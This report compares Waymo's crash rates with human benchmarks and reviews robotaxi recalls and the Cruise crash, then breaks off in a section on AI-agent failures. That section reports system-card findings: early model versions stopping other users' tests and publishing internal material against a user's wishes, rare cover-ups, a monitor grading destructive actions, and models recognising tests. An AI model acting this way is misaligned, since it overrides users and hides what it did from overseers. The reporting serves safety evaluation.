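The benchmark starts from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. For the benchmark, Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because its own total includes every crash one of its cars was in, whoever caused it. In 2022, American police recorded about 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi as safe as the average driver would therefore look much worse than average if it were compared with the crash rate.

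Waymo also corrects the human benchmark for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82 to 74 percent. The benchmarks for air bag deployments and serious injuries don't include this correction.

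A third adjustment deals with location, since human drivers crash more often in dense districts:

benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate there)

Suppose, with invented figures, that people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with 5, the rate people would have if they drove that same mix. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

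Waymo's own researchers have published the methods in peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and found statistically significant reductions in all three outcomes. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less common than among human drivers (95 percent interval 87 to 99), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. The overall estimate has also been stable: *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found an 85 percent reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles.

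### Independent analyses

In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled under-reporting differently. They read the narratives of 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to the end of 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. Driverless Waymos were in 64 of the crashes in that 22 percent, over about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68 percent below the human rate in the same urban areas (interval 60 to 75 percent), and their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

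The result was weaker in San Francisco, where Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35 percent lower. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS compared Waymo with whole urban areas, not with the districts where it drives most. Their human benchmark for San Francisco was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while the human benchmark Waymo now uses is 6.71. Under-reporting explains only a little of that gap, so the choice of area matters a great deal. The two methods still give similar overall reductions in injury crashes, because IIHS also counted far fewer of Waymo's crashes as injury crashes a person would report.

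Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Newer cars therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage, although vehicle age is a serious problem in Tesla's comparison.

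### Whether the remaining crashes are worse

Waymo's injury crashes were less likely to be severe than those expected from human drivers, the opposite of what Wiener's law would predict. About 1.6 percent of Waymo's injury crashes caused a serious injury or death (3 of 183), compared with 5.7 percent of those expected from human drivers (58 of 1,024). The 95 percent interval for Waymo's share is 0.3 to 4.7 percent, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

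Waymo corrects the 1,024 for under-reporting but not the 58, which affects this comparison. If it corrected neither, the human share would be 8.3 percent and the gap would widen. The gap would shrink if people leave more minor injuries unreported than NHTSA estimates. About 80 percent of injury crashes would have to go unreported to bring the human share down to Waymo's, but if 43 percent did, the difference could already be due to chance.

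Comparing serious crashes with air-bag crashes avoids the problem, because neither benchmark has a correction. Waymo had about 4 serious crashes for every 100 in which an air bag deployed, compared with 13 in the human benchmark. The upper limit for Waymo is about 11. These figures are ratios of two counts rather than shares, because a car can seriously injure a pedestrian without setting off an air bag.

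Waymo may have undercounted serious crashes, because it relies on police reports to classify injuries and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If seven more of the 183 crashes were serious, Waymo's share of serious crashes would be about the same as human drivers'.

The crashes may also be no less severe for the people in them. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 19 percent had an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 45 percent of those with people in the Waymo and 42 percent of crashes with human drivers. An empty car reduces harm because it has no occupants to injure, but this doesn't make a crash milder for anyone who is present.

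Road speed probably contributes too. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's location adjustment removes only some of this difference because fast and slow roads can run through the same small area. The data are good evidence that Waymo's remaining crashes are not more severe on average, but weaker evidence that automation itself made them less severe.

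### Which crashes remain

The reductions differ widely by type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
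| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but a sixth of those in the human benchmark. A robotaxi can avoid hitting the car ahead but has much less control over whether the car behind hits it. IIHS found that Waymos struck another vehicle from behind 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were struck from behind 40 percent less often. The 40 percent difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that cautious braking makes Waymos unusually likely to be hit.

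Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an air bag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in 12 more, another vehicle or a bicycle ran into a moving Waymo. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and four had mixed or unclear causes. The article concluded that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. It relied on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes, which may favor the company.

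Too much caution can still be dangerous. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo. Police data on human drivers also omit untouched vehicles, so the rule is consistent, but it leaves out harm that a robotaxi can cause without contact.

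In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, and the car ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Moving can be worse, as it was in San Francisco in 2023, when another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped on top of her and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Neither a fixed rule to stay put after a collision nor one to clear the road would have been right in both cases.

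Some errors involve too little caution. In May 2026, after the period the review covers, a police officer signalled a Waymo to stop at an intersection. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the car stopped, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, then drove forward and collided with another vehicle.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. The child, who had stepped out from behind an SUV, suffered minor injuries. It was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

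Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It also cited a peer-reviewed model in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. That estimate is plausible, since a computer can begin braking sooner than a person, but it covers only the reaction after the child appeared. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly because a crossing guard, other children and double-parked cars were nearby. NHTSA is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", according to The Washington Times (2026).

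The speed limit on that stretch was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from about 16 mph (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9). If the car had been travelling at 15 mph and the child had appeared at the same distance, the same braking would have stopped it in time.

The NTSB is also investigating but has not yet given a probable cause. In its preliminary findings, it reported that the weather was clear, the road was dry, and a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

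### Deaths and the Kalra and Paddock calculation

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Level 4 vehicles in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) lists three later fatal crashes that involved a Waymo. The table also includes the Uber crash in Tempe.

| Date and place | What happened | Apparent fault |
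|---|---|---|
| March 2018, Tempe | An Uber test car hit a woman crossing the road. | The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but the software also failed. |
| January 2025, San Francisco | A crash involving at least five other vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person. | Not Waymo |
| 2025, Arizona | A motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. | Apparently not Waymo |
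| August 2026, Dallas | A crash involving a Waymo and other vehicles killed a pedestrian. | Apparently not Waymo |

Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show whether its death rate is below the human one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher than the national one. Waymo had driven almost exactly that distance by June 2026, but two people had died in crashes involving its cars. With two deaths, the required distance rises to about 580 million miles, and with three, to about 710 million. The fleet adds around 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so at that pace it would reach either distance in 2028. Any further deaths would raise the required distance again.

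Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to show that it is better than human drivers by a given margin. For an 80 percent chance of proving the difference at the 95 percent confidence level, their formula is:

miles = r × (2.49 ÷ (h − r))²

Here h is the human death rate per mile and r is the fleet's. If r is 20 percent below h, the formula gives about 11 billion miles. Larger improvements take far fewer miles to detect. The formula becomes unreliable when it predicts only a few deaths, but an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles if r is 80 percent below h.

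A fairer benchmark than the national death rate is how often human drivers are involved in fatal crashes on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities, which is about 2.2 times per 100 million vehicle miles in the IIHS data. The national rate includes freeways and counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, and Waymo was involved in two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but just misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The Dallas crash has since added another death.

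Deaths also complicate the finding on severity. Waymo's injury crashes may be no less likely than human drivers' to kill someone, although two fatal crashes are too few to settle it. According to Waymo's city figures, two of its three serious crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, so the two fatal crashes are probably among them. Two of Waymo's 183 injury crashes were fatal, or 1.1 percent. The human share is about 1.0 percent with Waymo's correction for under-reporting applied to the IIHS figures.

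Waymo has tried to make up for the shortage of data by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and putting its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately the simulation predicts what other road users would have done.

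### What critics say the comparison leaves out

Waymo collects the data, writes most of the studies and benefits from the results. Sceptics quoted by the Los Angeles Times warn that robotaxi companies have an incentive to under-report or misclassify incidents. Waymo replies that NHTSA can investigate gaps in its reports and that anyone can download the mileage and crash numbers and repeat the analysis. Publishing the data addresses much of this criticism, though IIHS still had to trust Waymo's mileage figures. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but that the federal reporting system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

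The results apply only to the places where Waymo has driven. The cities it serves get little snow, and the benchmark leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them. California barred its cars from freeways in November 2026 after they repeatedly entered closed lanes. Matthew Raifman, who studies robotaxi crashes at Berkeley, thinks automated vehicles are probably a good deal safer than people in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today".

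The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't make a system safe, because a sober, attentive person could beat it too. Waymo replies that it measures its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers travel.

Empty miles weaken the safety case somewhat. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), by a campaigner for public transport in San Diego, notes that nearly half of the 121 million miles Waymo drove in California over 18 months had no passenger. If half of all miles are empty, the cars drive two miles for each mile with a passenger, and injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be about 64 percent below the benchmark instead of 82 percent. That comparison is right for a rider who would otherwise have driven, but it fits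 less well for one who would have taken a human taxi, because those also travel empty between fares. For someone who would have walked or taken a bus, the ride adds car traffic.

Crash counts can overstate Waymo's safety as well as understate it. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. In June 2025, however, NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report every minor contact, which probably explains much of the drop. Crash rates also leave out harm that doesn't involve a collision. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) argues that a car can be safer on average and still cause a serious problem by blocking an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus.

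### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Waymo's record can't be generalized to other companies. IIHS judged that 35 percent of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough that a person would or might have reported them to the police, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. It could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise or any other competitor because only Waymo published its driverless mileage.

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025. It reported two injury crashes that July and none from August to the following March, according to Understanding AI. Tesla initially withheld descriptions of its crashes, but NHTSA's data later included them. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator was driving in at least two of the crashes. In July 2025, a safety monitor in the car asked for help, and the remote operator drove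 it up a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026, a remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Tesla's remote staff can take the controls, while Waymo's advise the software, so Tesla's robotaxis can crash under remote human control.

In other crashes, Tesla's robotaxis clipped the mirrors of other vehicles, and one hit a dog, which survived. These incidents don't suggest that Tesla's crashes are unusually severe, but its fleet is far smaller than Waymo's. The cars also avoided late nights, when crash rates are higher. The Los Angeles Times reports that Tesla recently began running its Austin service until 11 p.m. instead of 10. Even with mileage data, a crash rate for rides with a safety monitor would measure the combined performance of the software and the monitor.

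## Robotaxi failures that whole fleets share

A software defect can put every robotaxi in a fleet at risk, as MCAS did with the 737 MAX. Waymo's fleet now has nearly 4,500 cars.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 3,000 cars each meet one stopped school bus. If each car has its own human driver with a 1 percent chance of passing the bus illegally, about 30 will pass, usually between 20 and 40. If all the cars run the same program, and there is a 1 percent chance that it has a bug that makes it pass stopped buses, there is a 99 percent chance that none will pass and a 1 percent chance that all 3,000 will. The average is 30 in both cases. Real software falls between these extremes because most bugs cause an error only in particular circumstances.

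A shared bug can be hard to see in a fleet's crash rate because the rate averages over all driving. If a situation takes up one mile in 10,000 and the fleet crashes there 100 times as often as people do on average, the fleet's overall crash rate rises by only 1 percent of the human rate. A fleet that would otherwise be 82 percent below the human rate would still be 81 percent below it.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

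American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week by then, so NHTSA thought earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

Austin's school district documented 19 violations in which Waymos passed stopped school buses. In one, the car passed the bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car and was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo says nobody was injured.

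In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a single software release. The release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, this feature sometimes made a car that was waiting for a school bus drive on, because the software calculated that the car was blocking the bus.

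The first known case was on 22 September, and every affected car had new software by 17 November, 56 days later. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. At Waymo's long-run rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet would have had about 11 injury crashes. If one of the cars had also hit a child beside a bus, the total would have been 12, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

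In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars and said all of them had the defect. The software update was already complete, but cars kept illegally passing school buses. The Austin school district reported five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that can't explain the incidents in 2026. The NTSB is investigating two in Austin, on 12 and 14 January, and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, another on 25 March.

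The district had asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would comply. The 12 January incident happened at 7:55 a.m., so the cars were evidently still running at those times.

NHTSA opened a query into the recall on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The fix may still have reduced the weekly rate of incidents, since the faulty release was on the road for only about nine school weeks and roughly 36 more passed between the fix and the query. If half the incidents had come after the fix, the weekly rate would have fallen by three-quarters. Because more than half did, the rate fell by less than that, if it fell at all. Outsiders can't calculate the change because the public version of NHTSA's filing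 leaves out the total number of incidents, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a count of violations, because a car can illegally pass a school bus without getting a ticket. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concluded that the recall had not fully fixed the problem, and the cases from January and March support his conclusion.

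### A wrong answer from remote assistance

The incident on 12 January had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo travelling in the opposite direction to the bus was the first vehicle to stop for it. Four other vehicles then drove past. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Another vehicle followed it, but there was no crash.

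Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, so the Waymo did no worse than most of the traffic around it. But the software had stopped correctly, and the human backup then wrongly made it pass the bus. The software's question shows that it had already detected a possible school bus. If it had been programmed to wait whenever it was in doubt, the result would have been a short delay.

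Remote workers have even less time to understand a situation than Bainbridge's plant operators. They join partway through, judging a street scene in another state, and the car may act on their answer within seconds. Since the same staff serve the whole fleet, a misleading instruction or a bad procedure could lead to the same wrong answer many times. A Senate investigation has raised concerns about how much robotaxi companies rely on remote workers, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet.

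### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway failures also came back after a fix. The company lists 13 events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six times on 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

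Some of the cars carried passengers. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights in May (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Police chased it until it left the freeway. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reported no injuries or deaths in the 13 events.

Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May and began updating them in mid-June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and all 3,871 recalled cars had the update by 29 June.

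Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 incidents.

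California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The second closed-lane recall, numbered 26E086, covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars and has no software remedy yet. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

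The crash record showed little sign of these problems. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported both the ban and the newspaper's own finding that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. The human benchmark in Waymo's published comparison also excludes freeways, so the comparison can't show how safe the cars are there.

### Flooded roads and hand signals

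On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The software detected water that might be too deep, but it slowed the car instead of stopping it. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep all 3,791 cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding.

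That restriction works only if Waymo can predict where the water will be. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. When Waymo filed the recall that month, it was still developing a permanent remedy.

One of the 2026 recalls, 26E087, did follow a collision. On 8 May, the car lost sight of the officer who had stopped it and drove into another vehicle. AutoSpies does not report whether anyone was injured. Waymo sent out the update between mid-September and early November.

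### When many cars stop at once

A stationary robotaxi is usually safe for the people inside it, but several dozen stopped at once can block a city's streets. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights and obstructed emergency crews. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that the cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them.

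A backup that works for one car can fail when the whole fleet needs it. Waymo explained after the power cut that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

Software can also stop a fleet without any outside event. In 2026, a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, left at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the middle of the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

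The clearest example of possible harm comes from Austin, where a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance shortly after two in the morning on 1 March 2026. The ambulance was heading to a shooting in which three people died and 15 were injured, and the crew had to take another route. A police officer eventually drove the car into a garage. Over the next 20 minutes, firefighters reported up to five more Waymos in the way nearby, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz.

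If a patient had died after the delay in Austin, the death would not have counted toward Waymo's crash rate. To blame the delay, investigators would have had to show that an earlier arrival would have saved the patient. Human drivers block ambulances too, and nobody has a good figure for how often. But an officer can usually tell a driver to move, and a hundred drivers are unlikely to get stuck for the same reason at the same time.

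California has begun to record such failures separately. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks traffic rules, and the company must pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or 24 if someone could have been injured. Companies must also answer emergency services within 30 seconds and move their cars out of a prohibited area within two minutes of an order. The power cut suggests that companies will find these deadlines hardest to meet in the emergencies where they matter most.

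### The Cruise crash of October 2023

None of Waymo's fleet-wide failures is known to have caused a serious injury, but a defect in the cars of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, did. That defect is the clearest case of automation making an accident worse.

On the night of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled.

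1. The Cruise car braked, but it hit the woman at about 19 mph and ran over her before it stopped.
2. Its software misclassified the collision as an impact from the side and did not recognise that she was under the car.
3. After a collision of that kind, the software was designed to move the car out of traffic. It therefore set off again toward the kerb.
4. The car dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph before it stopped for good. She survived with severe injuries.

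She would have been badly hurt even if the car had stayed where it first stopped. But the dragging was an induced harm, because it came from a feature meant to keep a damaged car from causing another crash. Most drivers who knew they had hit someone would not have moved the car, although drivers who flee or don't notice a victim sometimes drag them too.

The next day, Cruise staff met regulators and did not tell them about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen video only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, but that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal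 prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and two days later the company stopped driverless service everywhere. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Withholding information probably damaged the company as much as the crash did, because regulators could no longer rely on what it told them about its other cars.

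Cruise estimated that before the recall, the defect could have led to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only a few million miles without a driver, so Cruise could easily have missed the defect in testing and early service. But at that rate, a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter, as Waymo's does, would have such a collision once every two and a half weeks to six months.

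### How fast companies can correct or halt a fleet

Robotaxi companies have an advantage over carmakers here. Waymo owns its cars, so it could restrict the whole fleet on the day of the San Antonio flood without contacting any owners, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* notes. A human driver who learns from a mistake improves one car, while a good software update improves all of them. But the record of the five Waymo recalls is mixed:

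| Failure | Known events | Injuries | Time from first known event to fleet-wide response |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | At least 25 before the recall query | None | 56 days to an update, with later violations |
| Flooded roads | 1 in the recall filing | None | Restricted the same day |
| Closed lanes, April and May | 13 | None reported | 79 days to an update, with later incidents |
| Closed lanes, October and November | 11 | None | About six weeks to a freeway ban |
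| Hand signals | 1 collision | Not stated | About six months to an update |

Restricting where cars drive can be done in hours, but correcting the software usually takes weeks or months. Rushing a correction is risky too, since an ordinary update created the school-bus problem. Waymo released the correction for that problem in stages over 12 days. A staged release limits the damage if the new version has its own bug, but it leaves the old bug in the remaining cars for longer.

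A fast response also depends on someone deciding to act. Waymo could have left the freeways after the first incidents in October, but it left them nationwide only after California ordered it off the state's freeways. It acted much faster in May, when it withdrew the day after seven cars entered construction lanes.

### How worrying the injury-free failures are

A defender of Waymo could say that these new types of failure have hurt almost nobody, and the cars' overall injury record supports this. Waymo also points out that the sensors and software for avoiding people were fully working while its cars passed school buses. This second layer of protection, which has worked so far, means that a car can break the law beside a bus and still brake for a child who steps out.

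The failures may instead be early signs of a severe event. Cars entered closed lanes at speed, where people may be working. No injuries were reported in the 24 closed-lane events, but even if the events were independent, the chance of an injury in each could be as high as about 12 percent. The uncertainty is larger because they were not independent, with five happening in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another.

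Waymo's cars have had about 55 fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark. A shared failure would have to cause about 55 more to cancel that benefit, and even a terrible night in a construction zone would not cause that many. A robotaxi also carries only a few people and can normally stop, whereas a defect such as MCAS on the 737 MAX can kill everyone on an airliner before anyone can intervene.

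The evidence so far fits the milder reading better, but the repeated failures after fixes make that less reassuring. Waymo had two chances to correct its cars' behaviour in closed lanes before the ban, after Phoenix and after the Bay Area. The most likely source of serious harm is probably a rare defect like Cruise's, which injures one person at a time in a fleet large enough to meet the triggering situation every few weeks. A mass stoppage during an earthquake or a large fire would be a more sudden danger, because stalled cars would fill the streets when ambulances most needed to get through.

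## What is known about how often and how badly AI agents fail

Waymo can divide its crashes by the miles its cars drive, but developers of AI agents don't publish how many tasks their agents carry out. The evidence on agents' failures comes from developers' reports, tests by outside evaluators, and detailed investigations of a few incidents.

### Anthropic's claim about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking and programming skills. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic calls it the best-aligned model the company has released, "by a significant margin", meaning that it comes closest to behaving as the company intends. Anthropic also believes that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it has released.

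Anthropic argues that a more capable model can do more damage when it acts wrongly, because its methods are harder for users to follow and because users give it more freedom and check its work less often. It compares such a model to a careful, experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs.

The short version in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* is that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. The guide comparison also depends on exposure, because better guides lead harder climbs:

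total harm = number of tasks × expected harm per task

If people hand over more tasks, total harm can rise even if expected harm per task falls. Anthropic's statement about risk is therefore not by itself a claim that automation trades small failures for large ones.

Anthropic reports that reckless or destructive actions are rarer with Mythos Preview than with earlier models, but tend to have more dramatic consequences. The evidence includes a few dozen significant incidents during the company's own use of the model. In one, a researcher asked an early version to stop a single test, and it stopped every other user's similar tests. In another, an early version published internal technical material against the user's wishes. The most severe incidents all involved early versions that had not yet received some of Anthropic's most effective training.

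Anthropic does not report the total number of tasks from which the few dozen incidents came, or a comparable count for older models, so the claim that consequences have grown rests mostly on its judgment. It does report that its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool.

Anthropic's tests had not predicted these incidents. On every test of how the model tends to behave, all versions appeared less risky than the older Claude Opus 4.6. But the automated tests poorly reproduced long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents happened. Anthropic admits that it didn't know how risky the early versions were when it first used them.

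### Failure rates in successive models

*Overview*, an online summary of the system card, gives a destructive action rate of 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview, down from 25 percent two generations earlier. If both figures come from the same test, the average destructive action would have to do about 31 times as much harm as before to offset the lower rate.

Later models haven't improved steadily. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. But the more capable Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's system card, did only about as well as Opus 4.8 on alignment tests and slightly worse than Mythos Preview.

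OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often and how severely its flagship model and the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol, misbehaved on 54,218 programming tasks from the company's own records. For each task, OpenAI gave both models the earlier conversation and had them produce the next turn, while another model simulated the responses of the software tools. An automated monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

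| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks flagged at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Share of flagged tasks at level 3 or above | 0.69% | 0.46% |

Severe flags fell by 53 percent (95 percent interval about 30 to 69 percent) and mild ones by 30 percent, so the average flagged action became slightly less severe. Anthropic reports the opposite for Mythos Preview. However, the fall in the share of flags that were severe is just small enough that it could be due to chance.

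The simulation covers only one turn of each task, so it can miss failures that build up over hours. In 9.6 percent of tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it had recognised a test, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI left out those cases, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer level 3 flags.

### Why better agents may not fail less often in use

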